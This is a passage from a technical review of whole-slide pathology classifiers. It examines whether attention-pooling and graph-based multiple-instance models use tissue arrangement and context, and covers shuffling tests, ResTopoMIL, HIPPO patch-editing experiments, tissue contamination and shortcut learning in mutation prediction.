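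The second column of the table contains the November correction. AB-MIL and DS-MIL never receive coordinates, so shuffling them cannot affect the output, and the test is uninformative about what these models learned. The changes of 0.0004 must have another source. Li and colleagues note that their proof assumes no randomness, such as dropout, when the network runs. TransMIL does have a positional component, but it places the patches on its own padded grid, which need not change when the slide coordinates do. Li and colleagues therefore treat all three as controls whose effective input stayed the same, rather than as models that failed to learn from position.

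An AB-MIL classifier cannot use the arrangement of patches to grade a prostate, so for a user it may be as bad as a model that has coordinates but does not use them. Fixing AB-MIL requires a new component, whereas the other model needs different training.

Only the last two rows of the table are relevant to unused coordinates. On PANDA, shuffling changed 2DMambaMIL's probabilities by 0.009 on average and its label on 1.8% of slides. For PatchGCN the figures were 0.017 and 3.2%. So both models use arrangement to some extent, and PatchGCN uses it a fair amount on BRACS. Whether they respond too little, and so count as spatially blind, depends on how much information arrangement adds beyond composition on these slides, which nobody has measured directly. The figures also lack an estimate of variation between training runs. 2DMambaMIL's AUC on PANDA had a standard deviation of 0.0075 across five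 runs, about as large as the drop in AUC after shuffling, so a copy from another run might respond quite differently to shuffling.

A classifier that performs worse on shuffled slides also isn't necessarily reasoning soundly. Full shuffling puts fat, tumour and duct wall side by side in combinations that no specimen contains, so part of the drop may be a reaction to unnatural input. A network may react in the same way to the black square that replaces deleted tissue.

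### A task that only arrangement can solve

Composition and arrangement are hard to separate on real slides, so Li and Su built an artificial task from handwritten digits. Each "slide" is a bag of 50 digit images, each with a position in a square. An ordinary image network converts the images into embeddings.

In the composition version, all positions are random and a bag is positive if it contains at least one 9. In the spatial version, every bag contains one each of the digits 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, plus 45 even digits. In a positive bag, the five odd digits cluster around a random point, typically within about a twentieth of the square's width in each direction. In a negative bag, all 50 digits are scattered at random. Counting digits can't distinguish the two kinds of bag, because both have the same mix.

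AB-MIL scored an AUC of 0.998 on the composition version and 0.505 on the spatial one, while TransMIL scored 0.995 and 0.532. The composition scores show that the networks can handle digits. The spatial scores need the same caution as the shuffling results, because AB-MIL has no access to the positions and could not have done better than chance.

*Synthetic Data Reveals Generalization Gaps in Correlated Multiple Instance Learning* (2025) takes a similar approach with purely numerical data. A single instance in a bag can be ambiguous, and its neighbours help to resolve the ambiguity. Max pooling, mean pooling and attention pooling all fell short of the best possible predictor because none of them accounts for dependencies between instances. This result independently supports the claim that pooling loses information when context matters, but it cannot show how often context matters in pathology.

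### Why a network might not learn to use position

Li and Su suggest that composition is easier to learn than arrangement. Every patch on a slide contributes to composition, while the evidence from arrangement may be in only a few places, and the network has just one label per slide to learn from. If the network soon learns to predict most labels from composition, little error is left for it to learn anything else from.

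A formula makes this more precise. Suppose a model adds two scores, one from a composition branch and one from a graph branch, and converts the sum into a probability with the sigmoid function $\sigma$:

$$\hat{p}(X) = \sigma\big(f_{\text{comp}}(X) + f_{\text{graph}}(X)\big).$$

Training adjusts the graph branch's parameters $\theta$ in proportion to the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$. With the standard cross-entropy loss and a label $Y$ of 0 or 1, this gradient is

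$$\nabla_{\theta}\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\hat{p}(X) - Y\big)\,\nabla_{\theta} f_{\text{graph}}(X)\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over slides. The term $\hat{p}(X) - Y$ is the current error of the whole model, and it multiplies everything the graph branch could learn from that slide. Take a positive slide early in training, when the graph branch still outputs roughly zero. If the composition score is also zero, the probability is 0.5 and the error is −0.5. If the composition score has already reached 3, the probability is 0.95 and the error is −0.05. The graph branch then gets about a tenth of the adjustment, however informative the arrangement of that slide may be.

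This account has a gap. The graph branch has most to learn from slides where arrangement contradicts composition, but the composition branch should be wrong on those slides, so the error should stay large. For the graph branch to be left with too little error to learn from, the composition branch has to reduce the error on these slides too, for instance by memorising incidental features of the training set. Li and Su suggest something like this for the spatial digit task, where composition contains no real signal but a network can still fit noise in it.

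Li and colleagues make a more cautious claim than the May paper. They call the formula a conditional explanation and accept that it does not prove composition always comes first. They also plotted the gradients on PANDA and the TCGA breast slides. The graph branch's gradient generally declined when both branches trained together, but it rose at the start of the graph branch's own training when the composition branch had first trained alone and then stopped. However, part of that gradient came from an extra loss they had added to make the graph branch respond to position, and the plots do not separate that part from the rest.

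### Training composition first

Their remedy, ResTopoMIL, changes the order of training by starting with a composition predictor that has no access to coordinates. The predictor learns 32 typical patch appearances, called prototypes, and measures how closely each patch resembles each prototype. Averaging these resemblances over the slide gives a histogram, roughly the share of the slide that looks like each prototype, and a small network turns the histogram into a score. The researchers freeze this predictor after ten passes through the training data.

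They then train a graph branch, which links each patch to its eight nearest neighbours. Two successive graph layers mix each patch's embedding with those of its neighbours, and the branch averages the results over the slide to produce a second score. The model adds this score to the one from the composition predictor. Since that predictor is frozen, only the graph branch can correct the errors that remain.

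Those errors need not have anything to do with position, because a histogram of 32 prototypes omits much of what the patches look like. The researchers therefore add a "shuffle loss". During training, the graph branch also processes a copy of each slide with shuffled coordinates, and the loss penalises it if the two results are too similar:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{shuffle}} = \max\big(0,\ 0.3 - [1 - \cos(z, \tilde{z})]\big),$$

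where $z$ is the branch's summary of the intact slide and $\tilde{z}$ its summary of the shuffled one. The penalty disappears once their cosine similarity is 0.7 or less. A branch that disregarded the graph would produce identical summaries and pay the full penalty. When the finished model classifies a new slide, it uses only the intact graph.

On the spatial digit task, ResTopoMIL scored 0.987 with staged training, while the same architecture scored 0.684 when both branches trained together. This comparison is the clearest evidence for the training schedule, because the architecture didn't change. The staged version also lost hardly anything on the composition task, where it scored 0.994. The spatial result is weaker evidence for the proposed cause, because composition doesn't predict the label in that task, so the composition branch had no valid rule to learn first. Neither paper reports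 how the graph branch does alone on the spatial task, which would help show whether the composition branch interfered with it.

On real slides the gains are much smaller. Li and colleagues compared ResTopoMIL with the strongest of eight other models on each of nine tasks. For the five survival tasks they used the C-index, the chance that a model ranks two patients' risks in the right order. The p-values are adjusted for the nine comparisons.

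| Task | Difference from strongest rival | Printed 95% interval | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRACS, breast lesions (AUC) | +0.0166 | 0.0082 to 0.0249 | 0.0025 |
| PANDA, Gleason grade (AUC) | +0.0117 | 0.0063 to 0.0170 | 0.0016 |
| Lung cancer type (AUC) | −0.0006 | −0.0024 to 0.0012 | 1.0000 |
| Ductal or lobular breast cancer (AUC) | +0.0024 | −0.0015 to 0.0061 | 0.2582 |
| Clear cell kidney cancer survival | +0.0002 | −0.0062 to 0.0067 | 1.0000 |
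| Papillary kidney cancer survival | +0.0109 | −0.0240 to 0.0460 | 1.0000 |
| Lung adenocarcinoma survival | +0.0167 | 0.0113 to 0.0221 | <0.001 |
| Stomach cancer survival | +0.0182 | −0.0108 to 0.0255 | <0.001 |
| Endometrial cancer survival | +0.0038 | −0.0049 to 0.0121 | 0.9580 |

ResTopoMIL had the higher mean on eight of the nine tasks, and the researchers report four of the gains as significant. The stomach cancer row is inconsistent, because its interval includes zero, which normally means the data are compatible with no difference, but its p-value is below 0.001. The most likely explanation is a stray minus sign in the interval. In the other eight rows, the estimate is almost exactly in the middle of the interval. The middle of the printed stomach interval is 0.007, far from the estimate of 0.0182, but without the minus sign it would be 0.018. The paper's text also groups stomach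 cancer with the significant results. Until the researchers confirm the error, three of the gains can be counted as significant and the fourth as probably significant.

In the breast cancer row, the graph added almost nothing, even though the distinction between ductal and lobular cancer is one of Li and Su's main examples of a diagnosis that depends on arrangement. The strongest competing model, CLAM-SB, which uses attention pooling, reached 0.9814 without coordinates. This may be because single-file growth can fit inside one patch, which in these experiments was 256 pixels across, or about 128 µm at the usual resolution. The encoder may therefore have captured the pattern before any pooling, in which case the diagnosis would not require knowing how the patches were arranged.

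The graph, by contrast, is limited at long distances. With two layers and eight neighbours, a patch's final embedding reflects tissue up to roughly 0.3 mm away in each direction, well short of the 2 mm threshold that separates atypical ductal hyperplasia from low-grade carcinoma in situ. *Jigsaw Regularization in Whole-Slide Image Classification* (2026) argues more generally that graphs built from nearby patches mainly capture short-range relationships and can miss the global layout of a slide.

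### How much of the gain comes from arrangement

A model with a graph branch may score better even if the graph itself doesn't help, because the branch also adds a second way to learn from the patches' appearance. Li and colleagues tested this by replacing the graph branch with an attention-pooling branch that had no coordinates. The table gives the AUCs, with AB-MIL alone for comparison.

| Model | PANDA | TCGA breast |
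|---|---|---|
| Composition predictor alone | 0.9027 | 0.9486 |
| Composition predictor plus branch without coordinates | 0.9289 | 0.9752 |
| ResTopoMIL | 0.9426 | 0.9838 |
| ResTopoMIL with shuffled coordinates | 0.9052 | 0.9509 |
| AB-MIL alone | 0.9306 | 0.9727 |

The branch without coordinates recovered about two-thirds of the improvement over the composition predictor on PANDA and three-quarters on the breast slides, so most of the improvement did not require position. The composition predictor is a weak summary of composition, since AB-MIL alone did much better with the same embeddings. Arrangement could explain the remaining improvement of about 0.01 on either set, but some of that may also come from appearance that the attention-pooling branch missed.

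After shuffling, ResTopoMIL lost 0.0374 on PANDA and 0.0656 on BRACS, far more than PatchGCN or 2DMambaMIL, and it changed its label on 7.8% of PANDA slides. But the drop on PANDA is about three times its lead over the best model without coordinates and leaves it well behind AB-MIL, so shuffling evidently spoils more than the information about arrangement. The graph branch also carries information about appearance, and it mixes each patch with its neighbours, so random neighbours probably blur that information too. The shuffle loss had also trained this branch to respond to this kind of damage. The 0.0374 drop therefore measures how much ResTopoMIL relies on an intact graph, not how much the arrangement of tissue reveals about the Gleason grade.

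Gentler tests also suggest that the model uses information about which patches are neighbours. Moving, rotating, mirroring or scaling a whole slide leaves every patch with the same neighbours, and the AUC on PANDA stayed at 0.9426. Shifting each patch by up to a tenth of the distance to its nearest neighbour preserved 96% of the links and lowered the AUC only to 0.9421. The researchers also rewired the graph while keeping each patch's number of links the same and roughly matching the lengths of the links and the similarity of the patches they joined. Rewiring a quarter of the links reduced the AUC to 0.9349, half to 0.9237, and all of them to 0.9070. This steady decline makes it less likely that performance fell only because the input was unusual.

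They also varied where they rewired links, using CAMELYON-16 lymph node slides on which pathologists had outlined the metastases. Rewiring lowered the AUC from 0.973 to 0.921 at the border between tumour and normal tissue, to 0.941 inside the tumour, and to 0.950 inside normal tissue. The label records only whether a slide contains a metastasis, and moving tumour patches around does not remove one. Li and Su's standard is that a model should respond to rearrangement when the label depends on arrangement. It isn't clear that this label does, though a pathologist might find the focus on the border reassuring.

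Shuffling barely affected ResTopoMIL on the composition version of the digit task, where arrangement is irrelevant. Its AUC went from 0.9940 to 0.9938, and its predicted label changed for 0.2% of bags. Li and Su could not repeat this test on real tissue because they know of no public slide collection whose labels depend on composition alone. It is therefore not yet known whether the graph branch would pick up incidental layout on real slides with such labels.

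Other experiments help locate the source of the gain on PANDA. Training both branches together gave an AUC of 0.9299, compared with 0.9426 for the full method. Raising the graph branch's learning rate tenfold improved joint training to 0.9352, and giving more weight to difficult cases improved it to 0.9372. Under the formula, a higher learning rate helps only partly because it multiplies an adjustment that is still shrinking. Freezing is not enough either, since ResTopoMIL without the shuffle loss scored 0.9147, below both joint training and the graph branch alone (0.9215).

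The results for the breast slides are less orderly. Nine variants changed the number of prototypes, the number of neighbours or the 0.3 margin in the shuffle loss, and all had a higher AUC than the default. Combining the branches through a "mixture of experts", which learns how much to rely on each, also improved on the default, with an AUC of 0.9897. The breast task leaves so little room for improvement that it is a poor test of which design is best.

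### Evidence from other groups

Li and Su co-wrote both papers on spatial blindness, so independent results matter more. Most independent studies compare accuracy with and without positional information, which tests for spatial blindness less directly than shuffling a trained model's input.

Some results suggest that information about patch position helps. *Cracking Instance Jigsaw Puzzles* added positional encoding to four pooling methods on CAMELYON-16, and all four improved. A simple convolutional network, which processes patches together with their neighbours on a grid, matched the best of them. The paper's explanation is that neighbouring patches usually contain the same kind of tissue. If so, position may help mainly by letting a network average out noise in individual embeddings. This averaging is useful, but it doesn't require the network to recognise a gland or a breached duct wall.

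Other studies found little or no benefit from spatial context. In *Exploiting Label-Independent Regularization from Spatial Dependencies for Whole Slide Image Analysis* (2026), a standard graph network classified CAMELYON-16 slides with 86.5% accuracy, similar to traditional methods without a graph. The paper attributes this to incomplete use of position, and reports that an extra training task, reconstructing patch features, added 3.1 percentage points. These results could mean that spatial components need help to train, but they fit equally well with position helping little in a task where finding one tumour patch is enough.

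*MambaMIL+* (2025) found that adding any of three standard positional encodings to Mamba, a network that reads patches as a sequence, lowered the average AUC across five diagnostic tasks by 0.8–2.1%. The same encodings improved transformer models. According to the paper, Mamba already takes in position from the order of the sequence, so the encodings were redundant and may have blurred the features. If so, a model that doesn't improve when given extra positional information may still be using position.

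Ali, Richter and colleagues, in *Graph neural networks learn emergent tissue properties from spatial molecular profiles*, used molecular measurements of cells instead of stained slides. For relatively simple tasks such as grading breast tumours, models with spatial context did not significantly outperform models that used the cells without their positions. This makes it more plausible that composition is sometimes nearly enough to predict a label, even one that pathologists associate with architecture. For such tasks, a model whose output barely changes under shuffling may be ignoring very little useful information.

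*MIST* (2026), which predicts gene activity at many separate spots on a slide, provides the clearest contrast. Adding a component that uses each spot's nearest neighbours improved the correlation with the measured values by 0.016, and replacing the true neighbours with the same number of random ones lowered it by 0.031. The component clearly depended on real neighbours, even without a frozen composition predictor. One possible reason is that every spot has its own measured value, which gives the network far more information about its errors than a single label per slide can. This would agree with Li and Su's suggestion that slide-level labels are part of the problem, though *MIST* was not designed to test it. A direct test would be to train the same graph network on the same slides twice, once with a label for each region and once with only a label for the slide, and shuffle the coordinates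 in both cases.

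## What happens when surrounding tissue is hidden, removed or added

Shuffling the coordinates of a slide's patches changes only the layout of the tissue. Researchers can also change the tissue and measure how much a network's output depends on tissue that doesn't determine the label. This works even for attention-pooling networks, which don't use coordinates. For these networks, "surrounding tissue" can only mean the other patches on the slide, wherever they lie.

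### Blackening the edges of patches

PatchCamelyon is a public collection of 96 by 96 pixel patches cut from the CAMELYON-16 lymph node slides. Each patch's label, tumour or normal, depends only on its central 32 by 32 pixels, a ninth of its area. The rest of the patch is real tissue from around that square.

In *Does context matter in digital pathology?*, Tomaszewska, Sperkowski and Biecek (2024) used this margin to test whether networks rely on context as pathologists do. They took two convolutional networks and four transformers, all trained on intact patches, then covered the margin with a black border that widened inwards until only the central square was visible. The patches stayed the same size, so a change of scale could not explain the results.

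On intact patches, the networks had a recall of 0.78–0.86 and a precision of 0.94–0.97. Once the border covered the whole margin, recall fell by between 0.40, for DenseNet121, and 0.84, for a transformer pretrained with MoCo. The MoCo network's recall started at 0.84, so it now found almost no tumours. Precision fell much less, by at most 0.14. The networks' predictions were therefore mostly switching from "tumour" to "normal" rather than becoming random.

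Only 52–72% of patches, depending on the network, kept the same label at every border width. Some labels switched back and forth, usually when the probability was close to 0.5. The 52–72% range exaggerates the differences between networks, because the researchers widened the border one pixel at a time for the convolutional networks and about three at a time for the transformers. A patch's label could change up to 31 times with DenseNet121 (52%), but at most 10 times with the steadiest transformer (72%).

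Tomaszewska and colleagues conclude that context is valuable for a network's predictions. But pathologists look at surrounding tissue because it bears on the diagnosis, and this margin does not affect the label. Hiding it should not change the output, and neither should changing the shade of the stain.

Tumour in the margin still makes tumour in the centre more likely, because metastases are often wider than 32 pixels. A network that uses this correlation will often be right but will make mistakes at the edge of a metastasis, where the margin contains tumour and the centre does not. As the border grew, some predictions changed from a wrong "tumour" to a correct "normal", and the researchers suggest that the border had covered tumour cells in the margin. Others changed from a wrong "normal" to a correct "tumour", perhaps because healthy tissue in the margin had outweighed the tumour in the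 centre.

The black border is also a problem in itself, because the training images had none. DenseNet121's precision fell considerably while the border was still thin and covered little tissue. Recall for ResNet18, the other convolutional network, dipped when about 24 pixels of margin were visible, then rose until only about 8 were. Losing information should not improve performance, so the border was probably affecting the network's output. The MoCo network has the same architecture as two of the other transformers, yet it alone labelled nearly everything normal, so the central square must still have contained usable evidence of tumour. Both convolutional networks also average their features over the whole image before the final layer, so a tumour in the centre contributes little to the average when eight-ninths of the image is black.

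The experiment shows that these networks do not classify the central square on its own, but it does not show how much of the drop in recall came from missing context. It would help to replace the margin with real tissue from another patch instead of black pixels, or to train a new network on blackened patches and measure how well it classifies them from the centre alone.

### Editing the set of patches

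Attention-pooling networks allow a cleaner edit. Since they ignore position and accept any number of patches, leaving one out doesn't create a hole. Kaczmarzyk, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers*, built a method called HIPPO on this property. If $P$ is the set of patches on a slide and $f(P)$ the network's output, the effect of a region $S$ is

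$$\Delta(S) = f(P) - f(P \setminus S),$$

the output for the whole slide minus the output without that region. Researchers can also insert patches from one slide into another and measure the change.

Researchers can choose the region from a pathologist's outlines, from the patches with the highest attention, or by a search. The search leaves out each patch in turn, permanently removes the one with the largest effect, and repeats with the rest. Finding the most influential 1% of 10,000 patches this way takes about a million runs of the small network, so the software can also remove patches in batches.

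Kaczmarzyk and colleagues applied HIPPO to networks that detect breast cancer metastases in the CAMELYON-16 slides. The test set has 80 slides without metastases and 49 with them. Of those 49, 22 contain a macrometastasis, larger than 2 mm, and 27 contain only smaller micrometastases. The researchers trained five networks on each of six encoders, using patches 128 µm wide. For each encoder they kept the network with the best balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity. (Specificity is the share of cancer-free slides that a network labels negative.)

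In the table, the last three columns give recall on edited slides, all of which contain tumour.

| Encoder | Balanced accuracy, original slides | Tumour patches only | Micrometastasis added to normal slide | One particular tumour patch added to normal slide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNI | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| Virchow2 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Phikon | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| REMEDIS | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
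| CTransPath | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| RetCCL | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The figures in the first column are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same test slides to choose the best network. The five UNI networks averaged 0.98.

After the researchers removed every patch that touched an outlined tumour, the correct label was negative. The UNI network, which had made no errors on the original slides, still labelled 9 of the 22 macrometastasis slides positive. When the researchers also removed all tissue within about 1 mm of the outlines, it labelled 3 positive. The wider removal made little difference to the other networks. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues suggest that the UNI network may respond to changes that a metastasis causes in nearby tissue, or that it may have learned a less robust boundary between positive and negative slides. The pathologists' outlines may also have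 missed some tumour cells.

The UNI network labelled one slide containing a micrometastasis correctly when the slide was intact, but missed the micrometastasis when the researchers removed all the tissue outside the tumour. Its correct answer had depended on that tissue, so this is a fairly direct example of being right for the wrong reason.

The extra tissue was more of a hindrance for the other five encoders. When only tumour remained, recall for micrometastases doubled for RetCCL, and rose by 25% for CTransPath and by 4–6% for the other three.

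Attention weights add up to 1, so a large number of normal patches can easily leave a small tumour with little of the total weight. The CAMELYON-16 slides average about 10,250 patches. If every normal patch has a score of 0, a single tumour patch needs a score of about $\ln(10{,}249) \approx 9.2$ to get half of the total weight. With 16 tumour patches, each needs a score of only about 6.5 for them to get half the weight together. In the experiments, recall rose as the researchers added more tumour patches, and for most networks it levelled off at around 16 patches, or 0.26 mm².

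The last column of the table shows results for a single macrometastasis patch added to each of the 80 normal slides. The UNI network missed it on 33 of them. This is a serious weakness in a network with a perfect test score, but the column doesn't reliably show which encoder is best. RetCCL found this patch every time, yet found only 40% of complete micrometastases. When the researchers added randomly chosen tumour patches instead, UNI had the highest recall and RetCCL the lowest. The perfect scores in the last column may only mean that this patch was easy for those encoders.

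The researchers also searched for the largest amount of tumour a network could miss. They started with a slide without tumour and kept adding whichever tumour patch raised the output least. In some cases they could add up to 1.5 mm², or about 90 patches, before the label became positive. This search finds the worst case rather than a typical one. But most of the patches it chose looked similar to patches that did trigger a positive label, so a pathologist could not easily have predicted which tumours the network would miss.

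### When other tissue changes the answer

Tissue from around a tumour can trigger a positive label on its own. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues cut rings about 1 mm wide from just outside each of the 49 metastases and added them to normal slides. They averaged each network's output for each ring across those slides. The average was positive for 10 of the 49 rings with the UNI network and 5 with the Phikon network. When the rings started 256 µm further out, which makes stray tumour cells less likely, the counts were 7 and 5.

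These networks have no coordinates, so the rings' position next to a tumour can't have caused the response. The patches in the rings must have looked different from ordinary lymph node tissue. On real slides this difference may be a helpful clue, because tissue altered in this way often does have a tumour beside it. But it causes false alarms if something else, such as inflammation, alters the tissue similarly.

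Other tissue can also cause a network to miss a tumour. The CTransPath network missed the metastasis on one slide and gave most of its attention to fat. Removing the fat corrected the label. The researchers then added this fat to the other positive slides and counted how many correct labels it reversed. It reversed only one of 42 for CTransPath, one or two out of more than 40 for each of UNI, REMEDIS and Phikon, and five of 30 for RetCCL.

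The fat was decisive on the original slide but rarely on other slides, even for the same network. The fat itself may not have been the cause, because removing any large area of normal tissue gives the tumour a greater share of the attention. Removing the same number of patches of another normal tissue would help settle this.

Relying on tissue other than tumour cells can be justified. Lymphocytes inside a tumour are an established sign of a better prognosis, and Kaczmarzyk and colleagues tested whether survival models had learned this. Adding patches with these lymphocytes to high-risk slides lowered the average risk score from 0.37 to 0.20 in breast cancer and from 0.60 to 0.25 in melanoma. Removing them from low-risk melanoma slides raised the score from 0.06 to 0.13, still well below the high-risk level, so the model must have relied on other features too.

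HIPPO works on whole patches, so it cannot test the influence of a single gland within one. The edited slides may not resemble anything that could occur in a patient. The method requires a network that ignores position. In a graph network, removing a patch also removes its links to its neighbours, so the test would not separate the effect of losing the tissue from the effect of damaging the graph.

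Tests based on a pathologist's knowledge also need outlines, which most slide collections lack. *Towards interpretable prediction of recurrence risk in breast cancer* used pen marks on the glass to locate the tumour before running the same removal and tumour-only tests. Such marks are convenient, but loosely drawn ones include some of the surrounding tissue that the test is supposed to separate from the tumour.

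### Why attention is not influence

The formula for attention pooling explains why a patch can have a high weight and little influence. Let $z$ be the slide embedding, $h_k$ the embedding of patch $k$ and $a_k$ its weight. Removing the patch leaves the other weights in the same proportions and scales them up to total 1 again, which gives a new slide embedding $z_{-k}$. The original embedding is therefore a mixture, $z = a_k h_k + (1 - a_k)\,z_{-k}$, and so

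$$z - z_{-k} = a_k\,(h_k - z_{-k}).$$

The effect of removing a patch depends on both its attention weight and how the patch differs from the weighted average of the rest. If the patch equals that average, removing it changes nothing, even if it has half of all the attention. If they differ, the final layer determines whether the patch raises the output, lowers it or leaves it unchanged. Thousands of patches with tiny weights can have considerable influence together, though a single one rarely does.

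Kaczmarzyk and colleagues deliberately built an extreme example. They added a blue area to every slide without a metastasis, imitating a pathologist's marker pen, and trained a network on UNI embeddings. It reached a balanced accuracy of 1.0, and its attention maps highlighted the metastases, but removing the metastases did not change its predictions. The network had learned to label a slide positive if it contained no blue, and no heat map could have highlighted that absence. The network still had to assign attention weights on positive slides, and it gave high weights to the tumour.

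The researchers found less extreme mismatches in networks they had not tampered with. In survival models for breast cancer and melanoma, they removed the 1% of patches with the highest attention from slides with high risk scores. If these patches explained the scores, removing them should have lowered the predicted risk. But it rose in 40% of the breast cancer slides and 45% of the melanoma slides, so in those slides the patches had been lowering it. The melanoma model ranked patients barely better than chance (C-index 0.557), so its result is mainly useful as a warning about attention maps.

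Another network predicted whether brain tumours had a mutation in the *IDH* gene. The researchers took 38 slides on which it had missed the mutation and removed a fifth of the patches. Removing the patches with the highest attention corrected 16% of the errors, while removing the patches selected by HIPPO's search corrected 76%. The two selections typically overlapped by 70%. On one slide they overlapped by 89%, yet removing HIPPO's selection raised the predicted probability of a mutation from 0.24 to 0.93, while removing the high-attention patches raised it only to 0.30.

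This comparison favours HIPPO by design, because its search picks patches for their effect on the output, and the researchers scored both methods by that same effect. Correcting a label also doesn't prove that the removed tissue was misleading. A search with a fifth of the slide to choose from might also be able to turn a correct "no mutation" into an error, and the rate of such errors would be a useful baseline for the 76%.

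Newer methods try to measure influence in other ways. *ReaMIL* counts how few patches a network needs to reach a confident prediction, and plots how confidence rises as the network receives more. *SCALE* (2026) changes what tissue looks like without removing it. It uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to repaint patches with different tissue features, then runs the edited slide through the same classifier. However, *SCALE* uses attention to choose which patches to repaint, so it could overlook influence spread thinly over many low-attention patches.

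### Tissue from another patient

A slide can include tissue that doesn't belong to the patient, carried over on tools, in shared processing machines or in the water bath. According to Northwestern University's *When lab-trained AI meets the real world, ‘mistakes can happen’*, a pathologist who examines 80 to 100 slides a day can expect two or three to contain such tissue. Trained pathologists recognise it and ignore it.

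In *Tissue Contamination Challenges the Credibility of Machine Learning Models*, Irmakci, Nateghi and colleagues (2024) tested whether attention-pooling networks do the same. They trained three models on placentas and one on prostate biopsies, then added random patches from slides of other tissues, such as bladder, blood and small bowel, without changing the patient's own patches. A dose of 10% means 10 foreign patches for every 100 from the patient. The table draws on the fuller results in their 2023 preprint.

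| Task | Without contaminant | With contaminant |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting diseased maternal vessels | Balanced accuracy 0.74 | 0.69 with 1% prostate, near chance with 10% |
| Estimating gestational age | Average error 1.66 weeks | 3.36 weeks with 10% bladder, 6.87 with 30% |
| Classifying placental lesions | 4 slides wrongly labelled as clots | 26.5 on average with 20% blood, 64.2 with 70% |
| Detecting prostate cancer | 20 false alarms on 314 cancer-free cases | 51 with 10% bladder, 197 with 100% |

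The published abstract gives an error of 2.37 weeks for gestational age at 10% bladder, but the preprint's results section reports that figure for 5% bladder and a larger error for 10%. The abstract also describes the errors about clots as false negatives, while the detailed results describe false positives, in which the model labelled normal placentas as clots.

The direction of the error depended on the contaminant. In the model for diseased vessels, small bowel, fallopian tube and bladder caused false positives, while blood, umbilical cord and prostate caused false negatives. The attention formula helps explain this, because foreign patches with a total weight of $\alpha$ and a weighted average embedding $c$ move the slide embedding from $z$ to $(1-\alpha)z + \alpha c$. Each contaminant pulls every slide towards its own point, which may be on either side of the boundary between the labels.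 In the gestational age model, bladder tissue lowered the estimates for different placentas by similar amounts, so they stayed in roughly the right order even at 30% bladder. At that level, the average error had quadrupled, but R² had only fallen from 0.75 to 0.72.

The researchers took the ten bladder patches that received the most attention from the prostate model and added them to every case. The model then gave false positives for 306 of the 316 cancer-free cases (97%). The paper gives the area of these patches as 0.033 mm², but their stated width and magnification imply about 0.14 mm². Both figures are well below the 1 mm² average for real contaminants in earlier surveys.

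The 97% is close to a worst case, because the researchers chose the patches for the attention they attracted. The bladder slide also showed a low-grade tumour, so although the model was wrong to report prostate cancer, it may have been responding to features that tumours of the two organs share. Healthy bladder tissue would have been a better test of whether the model reacts to foreign tissue as such.

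The researchers also compared how much attention the models gave to foreign and native patches. At a 20% dose, 20 of every 120 patches are foreign, so an equal share of the attention would be 17%. Each of the four models gave several contaminants more than an equal share. The gestational age model gave the average prostate patch twice the weight of the average placenta patch. At that ratio, a 10% dose would receive about 17% of the attention instead of 9%. In one prostate biopsy with 10% bladder, three of the four highest-weighted patches were foreign.

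A model's error rates are much better evidence of harm from contaminants than its attention to them. Irmakci and colleagues regard any significant attention to contaminants as a critical failure, even when the answer is correct. This is hard to accept because, in their own results, umbilical cord was among the tissues that drew the most attention from the gestational age model, yet it caused no significant errors. Such attention may still undermine a pathologist's trust in a heat map.

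How often such errors would occur in a hospital remains uncertain. The study used only one slide of each contaminant, and another slide of the same tissue might have a different effect. Its encoders were trained on ordinary photographs, and encoders trained on pathology slides might separate the organs better. A 1 mm² fragment is a tiny part of a placental section, though a larger part of a needle biopsy. But some hospitals routinely put umbilical cord on the same slide as the placental membranes, in roughly equal amounts, and in that amount the cord caused a small but meaningful drop in the accuracy of the model for diseased vessels.

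### Too much context and too little

A network can rely too much on surrounding tissue yet make too little use of its position. In the HIPPO experiments, the UNI network still labelled slides positive after the researchers had removed the tumour, partly because of the tissue around it. It had no way of using the position of that tissue, which a pathologist would use to decide where to look for the tumour.

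The contamination errors combine the two faults more closely. Pathologists ignore a fragment of bladder on a prostate slide because they know which organ the specimen came from and can often see that the fragment lies apart from the biopsy. The network received neither piece of information, so it gave weight to the fragment.

A stronger response to surrounding tissue is therefore not always an improvement. On PatchCamelyon, the ideal network would give the same answer whatever the margin contained. But a network that distinguishes carcinoma in situ from invasive carcinoma should change its answer when the duct wall around the same cells is broken. A network that ignored everything outside the central square would pass the PatchCamelyon test but fail the duct wall test, so neither test alone is enough to show that a network uses context properly.

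## Correlated biology and laboratory traces as substitutes for the evidence

Heat maps and experiments that add or remove patches show which tissue a network responds to, but not which property of that tissue matters. A network can respond to the right cells and still predict the label from a correlated biological trait or from a trace of the laboratory that prepared the slide. Researchers cannot cut either one out of a patch, so they look for its influence by comparing groups of patients or slides in which its usual association with the label is weaker or absent.

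### Predicting mutations from stained tissue

Researchers have trained many networks to predict gene mutations and other molecular markers from routine slides, hoping to make testing faster and cheaper. Unlike a Gleason pattern, a mutation is not defined by how the tissue looks. Its label comes from a molecular test, so a network can predict it only from the mutation's effects on the tissue or from other traits that accompany it. *Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers* (2026), a review of 110 studies, concludes that routine slides do contain latent molecular information. This could be true even if the networks use only the accompanying traits, because those traits are also information about the mutation.

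A study in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* examined whether networks detect the underlying biology or rely on shortcuts. According to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* (2026), the researchers analysed more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers, and compared leading machine learning methods. The models often scored well overall, but frequently by relying on correlations between markers or on obvious tissue features.

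The main example is the gene BRAF. Tumours with a BRAF mutation often also have microsatellite instability (MSI), in which faulty DNA repair lets errors build up in short repeated sequences. A network can learn to predict the mutation from the visible signs of MSI, or of the two together. MSI and BRAF mutations are also two of the most popular prediction targets. Gustav, van Treeck and colleagues note in *Assessing genotype−phenotype correlations in colorectal cancer with deep learning* that few studies have systematically looked beyond MSI, BRAF and one other gene, KRAS.

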